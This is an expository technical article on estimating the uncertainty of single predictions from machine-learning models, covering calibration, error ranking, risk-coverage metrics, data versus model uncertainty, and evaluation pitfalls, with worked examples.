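# Estimating how far to trust a single prediction of a learned model

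## What an error estimate for one prediction is

A learned model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples, such as photographs with their labels or patients with their outcomes. It returns a prediction for any new input, even one for which the examples are no guide. An error estimate is an additional output that indicates how likely the prediction is to be wrong, or how far off it is likely to be. The simplest error estimate is a single number, called the uncertainty score, which is higher where an error is more likely. "Confidence" is the same number with the sign reversed. The field that studies these estimates is called uncertainty quantification.

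Developers usually report a model's average accuracy on test cases, which is a poor guide to any one case. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, trained a classifier to sort small patches of mammograms into normal and potentially abnormal. It was right on 92.6% of 13,390 test patches. For a radiologist looking at one patch, the relevant figure is 95.0% if the breast is almost entirely fatty and 87.7% if it is extremely dense. Accuracy was 82.6% for patches with architectural distortion, where the tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern, so the error rate for these patches was more than twice the average.

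Breaking the average down like this helps only for subgroups that somebody thought of and recorded, and each subgroup figure is still an average over easy and hard patches. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) write in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her own case.

### The forms an estimate takes

For a classifier, the obvious error estimate is the probability that the chosen label is wrong. A model that predicts a quantity, such as the diameter of a lump, can output an expected error size along with its answer, such as 14 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. It can also output an interval. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of true diameters will lie within two standard deviations of the prediction, here between 10 and 18 mm. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes a more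 flexible variant in which the model predicts quantiles directly, such as the values that the true diameter should fall below 5% and 95% of the time. The interval between them need not be symmetrical. The test of such intervals is their coverage, the share that contain the true value.

A classifier can do something similar by returning a set of possible labels ("cyst or fibroadenoma") that is larger for harder cases. Conformal prediction, explained in a later section, is the main way to build such sets. Finally, a conditional generative model draws samples of possible outputs for a given input. For example, a model that reconstructs a full image from a fast, incomplete scan might draw twenty versions, and the differences among them show which parts of the image to distrust.

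An interval around a probability is one form of error estimate that is easy to misread. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury. The CRASH prediction tool puts this patient's risk of death or severe disability within six months at 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The interval describes how much the figure of 0.59 might have differed if the tool's developers had studied a different sample of patients. It is not a range for the patient's actual outcome, which will be either 1 (death or severe disability) or 0 (neither), and both values lie outside the interval.

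Most neural-network classifiers arrive at their probabilities in the same way. The last layer computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the largest of these, 0.67, is the softmax confidence. Doubling all three logits leaves the same class on top but raises its confidence to 0.87. The confidence therefore depends on the scale of the logits, and nothing in the formula makes 0.87 correspond to an 87% chance of being right. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, according to a medical-imaging tutorial by CREATIS-MYRIAD. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, one as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and the other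 as "stone wall" at 88%. Softmax also compares the classes only with one another, so a classifier of cats and dogs that is given a photograph of a kettle still divides the probability between cat and dog, and may give nearly all of it to one of them.

### Calibration and error ranking

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 predictions, and 900 of them are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the stated probability matches the observed frequency. But it cannot help identify the 100 errors, because every prediction has the same confidence. That requires error ranking, which means giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty scores than right ones. Error ranking is usually measured by the error AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Here every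 pair is tied, so the error AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

Confidence scores can also separate right predictions from wrong ones perfectly and still be inaccurate as probabilities. Suppose a model gives 51% confidence to every right prediction and 49% to every wrong one. A cutoff at 50% catches every error, but the predictions given 51% are always right and those given 49% are always wrong. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) uses scores just above and just below 0.5 to make this point about separating positive from negative cases, and adds that recalibrating scores without changing their order doesn't change the AUROC. Such a recalibration can therefore make the scores accurate as probabilities without making them any better at finding errors.

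Which property matters depends on the use. A hospital that wants to know how many of next month's readings will be wrong needs calibration. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026), calibration gives the number of events to expect but not which ones they will be. A radiologist choosing which patches to look at again needs the ranking. Someone weighing the harm of a needless biopsy against that of a missed cancer will want probabilities that are calibrated and also differ from case to case.

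The gap also appears outside toy examples. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports datasets on which a model's confidence was much the same for its right and wrong answers. The paper concludes that better calibration methods would help, but this can only be true of methods that also reorder the scores. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a language model that gets 25% of questions wrong. Its confidence was well calibrated, with an error AUROC of 0.71, towards the lower end of the 0.70 to 0.85 they found in published work on factual questions. To bring the error rate down to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers too. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them.

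### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Data uncertainty (also called "aleatoric") is the spread in the true outcome that remains even when the input is fully known. For example, if a photograph is so blurred that it could show a cat or a small dog, people asked to label it will disagree, and adding a million photographs to the training set will not restore the missing detail. Model uncertainty (also called "epistemic") comes from what the model has not learned. If all the cats in a classifier's training set were furry, it may well mislabel a sharp photograph of a hairless cat that any person could label. Adding a few dozen examples of hairless cats to the training set would probably fix this.

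A single probability cannot distinguish between the two. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Before any tosses, the probability of heads is 1/2 for both. After ten heads in a row, it is still 1/2 for the fair coin but has risen to 11/12 for the unknown coin, if every bias was equally likely at the start. Predictions from small datasets behave like the unknown coin. Riley and colleagues simulated risk models developed on samples of between 50 and 5,000 people. With the small samples, the predicted risk for the same person could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on who was in the sample.

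The distinction is useful because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. In the CREATIS-MYRIAD tutorial, high data uncertainty is a reason for the clinician to order another test, while high model uncertainty is a reason not to rely on the prediction and to have the developers collect more cases like it.

The division between data uncertainty and model uncertainty depends on the information the model receives. A second, sharper photograph removes the uncertainty that the blur caused. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general point with two classes that overlap when the model has one measurement of each object and separate cleanly when it has two. But a model with more inputs has more to learn and needs more data, so the extra measurement turns some data uncertainty into model uncertainty. Even games of chance are random only relative to what the players measure.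 Höltgen recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette well enough to use in casinos.

What counts as data uncertainty also depends on the kind of model. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, large errors remain however much data they add. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, find that researchers disagree about what to call these errors. Some count them as data uncertainty because no straight line can do better, while others object that a curve would remove them.

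More training data does not always reduce model uncertainty, although model uncertainty is often described as the part that more data can reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. All training inputs are of one type, and their labels are coin flips. For inputs of a second type, the label depends on a hidden fact about which the training data contain no information. The standard formula classes all the uncertainty about that label as model uncertainty, yet no amount of additional data of the first type reduces it, while a single labelled example of the second type removes it. "Reducible" therefore has to mean reducible by some particular data that somebody could collect. A hospital that has just bought a new scanner, and has a large archive of images from the old one, may be in roughly this position.

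*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) finds no universally accepted definition of the two terms. They are still useful, as long as anyone who quotes a figure for data uncertainty also names the model and inputs it is relative to.

### Distribution shift

The new scanner is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained on. The inputs alone may change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The link between inputs and outcomes may change instead. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) mentions revised treatment protocols, after which patients fare differently from earlier patients with the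 same features.

A change in the mix of outcomes alone can make an error estimate wrong. In the mammography test set, 46% of the patches were abnormal, and the classifier was correct on 91% of the patches it flagged. If only 10% of patches were abnormal and the classifier behaved the same on each kind, that 91% would fall to about 58%, though its overall accuracy would hardly change.

Distribution shift is a particular problem for error estimates because they usually come from the same training data as the predictions. Ideally, the uncertainty score rises on unusual inputs, and sometimes it does. Hüllermeier and Waegeman are pessimistic about the extreme case. In their example, a series of tosses gives a good estimate of a coin's bias and a margin of error, but both are worthless if someone may swap the coin.

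### Why one case cannot test an estimate

After a biopsy, the radiologist knows whether the classifier was right about that patch, but not whether 80% was the right confidence to attach to it. A correct prediction is compatible with 80%, but also with 55% or 99%, and a single case can refute only a claim of certainty. Intervals have the same problem, since a true value outside a 95% interval may be one of the expected 5%. The only way to check is to gather many predictions with similar estimates and count how many were correct or, for intervals, how many contained the true value. Doctors already describe risks in terms of groups like this. For a five-year risk of death of 0.3, Riley and colleagues suggest saying that of 100 people with the same characteristics, 30 would die within five years.

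No test based on recorded outcomes can determine the true probability of a single event. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) imagine one world in which the chance of rain is 1/2 every day, and another in which somebody chose at random, before the start of time, the days on which it would rain. Records of rain cannot distinguish these worlds, although the true probability of rain tomorrow is 1/2 in the first and either 0 or 1 in the second.

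An error rate counted over a group depends on which group is chosen. The patch on the radiologist's screen can be grouped with patches from dense breasts, patches that show distortions or patches from women over 70, and each group has its own error rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) uses it to argue against the habit of reading a calibrated score as the probability for the individual. A score can be calibrated over all patients but badly miscalibrated for a subgroup, and two models with the same overall accuracy can give the same patient very different risks.

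Data can resolve part of such a disagreement. Roth and colleagues collect the cases where one model's probability is clearly higher than the other's. If there are many, the models' average predictions for that group differ, so at least one model must be wrong about the observed frequency. Correcting that model on the group makes it more accurate, and repeating the procedure brings the two models into agreement on nearly everyone. The models still differ on a few people, and the data can't show which model is right. Roth and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a panel of experts, which is practical because there are few of them.

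## Measuring whether a score separates right predictions from wrong ones

To test an uncertainty score, a developer runs the model on cases that have known answers and were not used in training. The developer records the model's confidence and whether the prediction was right for each case, then sorts the cases from most to least confident. The developer then accepts the predictions one by one from the top and calculates two rates at each step. The acceptance rate is the share of all predictions accepted so far, and the error rate is the share of those accepted that are wrong. The table shows these rates for ten invented predictions, three of them wrong.

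| Place | Confidence | Prediction | Acceptance rate | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.93 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.75 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.68 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.57 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

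A user who accepts only the top seven predictions gets an error rate of 14%, instead of 30% for all ten. Of the three withheld predictions, two are wrong and one is right. The error in third place has a confidence of 0.97, so avoiding it would mean withholding eight of the ten predictions. Plotting the last two columns gives the risk-coverage curve, where risk is the error rate and coverage is the acceptance rate.

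If the user already knows the acceptance rate, a single row is enough. A radiologist with time to re-read 30% of patches needs only the error rate at 70% acceptance. But people who develop uncertainty scores rarely know where users will put the cutoff. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers need a single number that covers all cutoffs.

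### What the summary numbers measure

Several such numbers are in use, and they answer different questions.

| Measure | Value for the ten predictions | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error AUROC | 0.71 | How often does a wrong prediction have lower confidence than a right one? |
| AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) | 0.187 | What is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all acceptance rates? |
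| Excess AURC | 0.122 | How much lower would that average be if every error were at the bottom of the list? |
| AUGRC (area under the generalized risk-coverage curve) | 0.105 | What share of all predictions are both wrong and accepted, averaged over all acceptance rates? |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.13 | How far are the stated confidences from the observed accuracy? |
| Brier score | 0.197 | How good are the confidences as probabilities? |
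| Log loss | 0.657 | The same, with a much heavier penalty for confident errors |

For the error AUROC, the three wrong and seven right predictions form 21 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. The wrong prediction has the lower confidence in 15 of them, so the error AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. The AURC is the average of the last column in the first table, 0.187. It would be 0.065 if the three errors were in the last three places, so the excess AURC is 0.187 − 0.065 = 0.122. Lower is better for all the risk-coverage area measures.

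These measures use only the order of the predictions. The expected calibration error uses the confidences themselves. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence, $\text{conf}_b$, with its accuracy, $\text{acc}_b$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into bin $b$. Take two bins, split at 0.8. The upper six predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and five are right. The lower four average 0.65 and two are right. The gaps are 0.117 and 0.15, which gives a weighted average of 0.13.

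The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With one prediction per bin it would be 0.31, mostly because of chance in the individual outcomes. Wide bins can make it too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, sampling noise aside, the binned ECE never exceeds the true calibration error. A published ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and the number of cases.

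The Brier score and log loss need no bins. If $c$ is the confidence, the Brier score is the average of $(1-c)^2$ for right predictions and $c^2$ for wrong ones. Log loss averages $-\ln c$ for right predictions and $-\ln(1-c)$ for wrong ones. For classifiers, developers often compute both over the probabilities of all the classes. Both improve with calibration as well as separation, so they can mislead anyone who only wants to find the errors. Suppose the model had given a confidence of 0.70 to all ten predictions. These confidences would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, yet their log loss would be 0.611, better than the 0.657 in the table, because the error in third place contributes more than half of the table's total log loss.

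### Comparing different models

Error AUROC works well for comparing two scores attached to the same model. It can be misleading for comparisons across models, because each score is evaluated on a different set of errors. Suppose the model in the first table had also got the prediction in ninth place wrong. Its error AUROC would rise from 0.71 to 0.83 even though the model would be less accurate, because the additional error is near the bottom of the list, where errors should be.

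Traub and colleagues designed the AUGRC to fix this. At each acceptance rate, it counts the silent errors, meaning wrong predictions that the user accepts, as a share of all predictions. It then averages over acceptance rates. The result depends only on the accuracy (acc) and the error AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2$$

Suppose two cases are drawn at random and the confidence of the second is used as the cutoff. AUGRC is the chance that the first case is wrong and still gets accepted. The formula's first term covers draws where the first case is wrong and the second is right but has lower confidence. The second term covers draws where both cases are wrong, and the first has the higher confidence half the time.

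A model with an accuracy of 0.90 and an error AUROC of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.0185. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and an error AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.036. The second model ranks its errors better but lets through about twice as many silent errors. In the ten-prediction example, the additional error in ninth place raises AUGRC from 0.105 to 0.12, as it should.

AURC also takes accuracy into account, but it gives far too much weight to errors near the top of the list. This is because it divides the number of errors by the number of accepted predictions, which is tiny at low acceptance rates. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weights. In a list of $n$ predictions, an error in place $t$ has weight $\frac1t+\frac1{t+1}+\dots+\frac1n$. With ten predictions, an error in first place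 counts about 29 times as much as one in last place. In AUGRC, the weight falls by equal steps down the list.

This can reverse a comparison. Suppose one score puts the three errors in places 1, 9 and 10, and another puts them in places 5, 6 and 7. The first has the better error AUROC (0.67 against 0.57) and the better AUGRC (0.115 against 0.135), but its AURC is much worse (0.324 against 0.197), entirely because of the error in first place. Someone who plans to accept only the top tenth of predictions should avoid the first score, but they can see that from the error rate at 10% acceptance, without averaging over all rates.

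Traub and colleagues found a real case in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, where one method had higher accuracy and better error ranking than another but a worse AURC. Four very confident errors, out of 446, were mostly responsible. The most confident errors of both methods turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the labels. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of the six datasets in the FD-Shifts benchmark.

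One weakness of AUGRC is that it averages over acceptance rates nobody would use. If a hospital will never withhold more than a third of cases, the part of the curve below 67% acceptance is irrelevant. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant range.

### Why no score reaches a perfect ordering

A perfect ordering would put every right prediction before any wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, accuracy among accepted predictions would be 100% until the acceptance rate $c$ reached $a$, and $a/c$ after that. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between this ideal and what real classifiers achieve. In the first table, the gap at 50% acceptance is 20 percentage points, since the top five predictions include one error. The excess AURC is the gap averaged over all acceptance rates.

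They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- data uncertainty, which makes some errors impossible to foresee
- a classifier too simple for the task, which makes errors that a better one would avoid
- a confidence score that puts cases in the wrong order
- sampling noise from a finite test set
- practical faults, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift

Only the third term reflects a flaw in the score. Data uncertainty alone can limit the error AUROC to a low value. Suppose a classifier has a 99% chance of being right on half of its cases and an 81% chance on the other half, and the uncertainty score reflects these chances exactly. The error AUROC is only 0.75, although no other score could do better on these inputs. An error AUROC of 0.75 can therefore come from a poor score on an easy task or an ideal score on a noisy one.

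Rabanser and Papernot compared several scores on three sizes of network using CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all logits by one number, lowered the calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most.

They also describe a check for ranking errors, in which a developer trains a small additional network to predict from the classifier's internal features which predictions are wrong. If this network identifies errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain usable information that the confidence doesn't reflect. On CIFAR-10, the additional network offered little improvement. On CIFAR-100 and on StanfordCars, a dataset of car models, it improved substantially on softmax confidence but hardly at all on the confidence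 obtained by averaging five networks.

Their results on language models need more careful interpretation. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model on multiple-choice questions and reported that the gap shrinks as the model gets larger.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Excess AURC | As a share of a random ordering's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
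| MMLU | 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

The last column corrects for accuracy. Excess AURC is meant to measure ranking alone, but Traub and colleagues point out that it also depends on accuracy. At accuracy $a$, a random ordering has an excess of $-a\ln a$, which shrinks as accuracy rises above about 37%. Measured against this baseline, the larger model is no better at ranking its errors, though it makes fewer of them.

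The smaller model's excess was 0.316 on the quarter of MMLU questions with the noisiest answers and 0.018 on the easiest quarter. The excess of a random ordering is never above 0.37, so confidence was of little or no help on the noisiest quarter.

### Tests for predicted quantities

When a model predicts a quantity, its errors have sizes, and the test has to compare them with the predicted spread or interval.

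For intervals, the first number to report is coverage, but it means little without width. A model that gives every lump a diameter between 0 and 100 mm will have nearly perfect coverage. Of two models with the same coverage, the one with narrower intervals is more informative. The interval score combines the two by adding a penalty to the width when the true value falls outside the interval. For 95% intervals, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 10 to 18 mm scores 8 if the true value is 15 mm and 48 if it is 19 mm.

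Overall coverage can also hide faults that cancel out. Intervals that are too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones may still cover 95% on average. The remedy is to group cases by their predicted spread and check each group. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, describe a measure that does this, the expected normalized calibration error:

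$$\text{ENCE}=\frac1N\sum_{b=1}^{N}\frac{\left|\text{RMV}_b-\text{RMSE}_b\right|}{\text{RMV}_b}$$

Here $\text{RMV}_b$ is the typical spread the model predicted in group $b$ (the root of the mean predicted variance), and $\text{RMSE}_b$ is the typical actual error (the root of the mean squared error). They tested decision-tree models that forecast temperature. A single model had an ENCE of 3.55, and an ensemble of ten had an ENCE of 1.08. Spreads that are too large cannot raise the ENCE above 1, so both models must have badly underestimated some of their errors.

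A model can get a perfect ENCE by predicting the same spread for every case, if that spread matches the average error. The usual safeguard is to also report how much the predicted spreads vary. More variation doesn't by itself mean better spreads, since the single model's spreads varied more than the ensemble's but were much less accurate.

The third test is rank correlation, which measures whether cases with larger predicted spreads tend to have larger errors. The C-index, a closely related measure, counts how often the case with the larger error in a pair also has the higher uncertainty score. This extends error AUROC to errors of different sizes. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) uses the C-index to test language models that mark students' work, where a mark can be off by one point or by several.

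Both numbers look disappointing even for a perfect estimate, because each error is a single random draw. A case with a true spread of 2 mm may happen to have an error of 0.1 mm, while a case with a spread of 1 mm has an error of 1.5 mm. If errors follow a bell curve around zero, the chance that the case with the larger spread also has the larger error is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}$$

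where $\sigma_2$ is the larger spread and $\sigma_1$ the smaller. When one spread is twice the other, this is only 70%. If half of all cases have a spread of 1 mm and half have 2 mm, a model that knows every spread exactly reaches a rank correlation of just 0.35. A correlation of 0.3 may therefore be close to the best possible. To find out, a developer can draw artificial errors from the model's own predicted spreads and compute the correlation that these would give.

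### Mistakes in the test itself

The precision of an error AUROC depends mainly on the number of errors in the test set, which can be small for an accurate model. Suppose 1,000 test cases include 20 errors and the error AUROC is 0.80. By a standard approximation, the margin of error is about ±0.12, too wide to separate most competing methods. With 200 errors in 10,000 cases, it falls to about ±0.04. A simple check is to resample the test cases many times and see whether the same method keeps scoring higher. Traub and colleagues did this 500 times for each dataset.

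Wrong labels do more harm than their number suggests. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for what happens when a random share $p$ of the right/wrong labels are flipped:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=\text{AUROC}\cdot(1-2p)+p$$

Measuring error AUROC requires cleaner labels when the model is more accurate. If right and wrong predictions are equally common, flipping 5% of labels lowers an error AUROC of 0.90 to 0.86. If the model is wrong in only 5% of cases, the same share of flipped labels lowers it to about 0.70, because half of the apparent errors are then right predictions with flipped labels.

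A program can't grade free text just by looking it up in an answer key, because the same right answer can be worded in different ways. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are both right, and a person or an automatic grader has to recognise this. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% used automatic grading. Of those, only 23% had compared the grader with human judgement.

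Common graders measure word overlap with a reference answer. One of them, ROUGE-L, scores the longer answer about Paris at 0.29 when the reference is "Paris", because five of its six words are not in the reference. Many papers count anything below 0.5 as wrong.

Random grading mistakes would push every error AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method, but a bias shared by the grader and an uncertainty score can make that score look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed this for length. A popular uncertainty score is based on the probability of the whole answer, which is a product of word-by-word probabilities, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. Overlap graders also tend to mark long answers wrong, so the score appears to find errors when both it and the grader are responding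 to length. Answer length alone, used as the uncertainty score, did about as well as serious methods under overlap graders, but came last when a language model did the grading.

Researchers can also make a method look better, deliberately or not, through their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple score, the probability of the least likely word in the answer. It was among the three best scores on 12.5% of datasets when they averaged over several language-model graders, and on 50% when they picked the most favourable grader for each dataset.

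Language models are better graders, though not good enough to use unchecked. Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers and found that language-model graders agreed most closely with the human grades. But if the same model produces both the uncertainty score and the grades, it may make mistakes in both on the same answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the error AUROC separately with several graders and averaging the results, which cut the random variation roughly in half with four graders. They also recommend including tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer exactly.

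Even accurate automatic graders can distort a comparison of uncertainty scores. Ilia and Aziz had people grade answers from four language models, then compared seven uncertainty scores under human and automatic grading. In one setting, the best score had an error AUROC of 0.92 with human grades. Under the better automatic graders, its AUROC fell by 0.11 on average, while that of the worst score fell by 0.07. Part of this difference arises because an AUROC of 0.92 can drop more before reaching 0.5, the chance level. But the ranking of the scores also changed, and graders with similar accuracy produced quite different rankings. With only 100 graded answers per setting, some of the changes in ranking must be due to chance.

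Ilia and Aziz recommend grading a sample by hand, computing the error AUROC of every method with the hand grades and again with the grader's, and checking whether the same methods rank highest. They conclude that checking how often a grader agrees with people is not enough.

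## Estimating error from a single trained model

The uncertainty scores that take the least compute need only the model that makes the prediction. A developer can calculate them from the model's output, add an output for the expected error before training, or compare the model's internal features with those of the training examples. A developer can also train a small second model to predict where the first one tends to make errors.

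### Softmax confidence, entropy and margin

A classifier computes class probabilities anyway, so softmax confidence is practically free, and so are two related scores. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities or logits. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same probability. Confidence (the highest probability), margin (the gap between the two highest) and entropy can disagree about which prediction is less certain. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give the same confidence as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first prediction is less certain by margin (0.2 against 0.4), but the second is less certain by entropy (0.95 against 0.67 nats).

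The choice between softmax confidence, the logit margin and entropy rarely matters in practice. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports an error AUROC of 0.9230 for softmax confidence and 0.9233 for entropy, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports averages of 0.876 for softmax confidence, 0.874 for the logit margin and 0.870 for entropy across 16 combinations of network and image dataset. The largest logit alone averaged only 0.804. It ignores the second-largest logit, so a prediction with logits of 10 and 9.9 looks safer than one with logits of 3 and 0, even though the first is almost a tie.

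Ordinary training tends to push confidence too high. Classifiers are usually trained to minimize $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct. The loss is 0.41, and doubling the logits lowers it to 0.14 without changing the predicted class. If the second class is correct, doubling raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. Misclassified training examples therefore limit how large the logits grow. But a large network can eventually classify nearly every training example correctly, and from then on larger logits almost always reduce the loss.

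A trained network makes more errors on new data than on its training data, but its logits stay large. By the end of training, Gogulapati's network had a loss of 0.0068 on the training images, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 99.3%. On 1,000 other images, its average confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy was 92.4%.

Overconfidence of this kind does little harm to error ranking. Gogulapati found only 8 of the network's 708 errors among the 5,000 test images with the highest confidence. Unfamiliar inputs do more harm. When Kalita and Singh tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks on images with added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the ranking also got worse.

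### Predicting a spread or an interval

A regression network has no class probabilities, so its developer has to add an output for the expected error. The most common design outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each input. Its loss follows from assuming that the true value $y$ is scattered around $\mu$ in a bell curve, which gives $y$ the probability density

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

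Training should make the observed values as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of the density, which is the loss given in Lightning UQ Box's *Theory Guide*, the manual of an open-source library of these methods:

$$L=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second term is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so a larger $\sigma$ reduces the loss from a given error. The first term penalizes a larger $\sigma$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $\sigma^2=(y-\mu)^2$ for a single case. For many cases that the network treats alike, the best $\sigma^2$ is their average squared error. Nobody has to label the training data with error sizes, because the network learns them from its own errors.

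The variance often comes out too small because the network learns it from errors on the training data. A network flexible enough to pass through every training point has no errors there, so the loss can fall without limit as the variance shrinks to zero. Milder overfitting also makes the variance too small, but by less. Suppose a network's typical error in lump diameter is 0.5 mm on its training scans and 2 mm on new ones. It will learn a standard deviation of about 0.5 mm, and the intervals of ±1 mm that should contain 95% of new diameters will contain about 38%. Stopping the training earlier helps, as does fitting the variance on cases that weren't used to fit the mean.

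The loss can also slow learning on hard cases. Its slope with respect to the predicted mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$, so for the same error, the slope is a hundred times smaller when the predicted standard deviation is 10 than when it is 1. If the network fits some hard cases badly at first, it can raise their predicted variance and then hardly improve its predictions for them. For some of its methods, Lightning UQ Box lets users train the mean alone at first and add the variance later.

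Quantile regression drops the bell curve and learns the ends of the interval directly. For the quantile at level $q$, the network outputs a value $t$ and has the loss

$$L_q=\begin{cases}q\,(y-t) & \text{if } y\ge t\\ (1-q)\,(t-y) & \text{if } y<t\end{cases}$$

At $q=0.95$, the loss is 0.95 per millimetre when $t$ is below the true value $y$ and 0.05 per millimetre when it is above. In general, raising $t$ slightly lowers the loss by $q$ per millimetre if $y$ is above $t$ and raises it by $1-q$ per millimetre if $y$ is below. The average loss is lowest when these effects balance, at $q\,P(y>t)=(1-q)\,P(y<t)$, which happens when a share $q$ of true values lies below $t$. Training one output with $q=0.025$ and another with $q=0.975$ gives a 95% interval.

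Overfitting narrows these intervals in the same way, because a very flexible network can fit both quantiles exactly to every training point. Separately trained quantiles can also cross, which puts the lower end of the interval above the upper end.

Both designs need only one or two extra outputs and estimate data uncertainty. On an input unlike anything in the training set, the predicted spread is an extrapolation like any other output, and neither loss forces it to be large there.

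### Training a second model on the first one's errors

Another way to avoid measuring errors on the training data is to run the finished model on held-out cases, record its error on each, and train a second model to predict that error from the input. This works even if the first model is a black box. But an accurate model makes few errors, so the second model has few to learn from. In Gogulapati's experiment, the first model made 76 errors on 1,000 held-out images.

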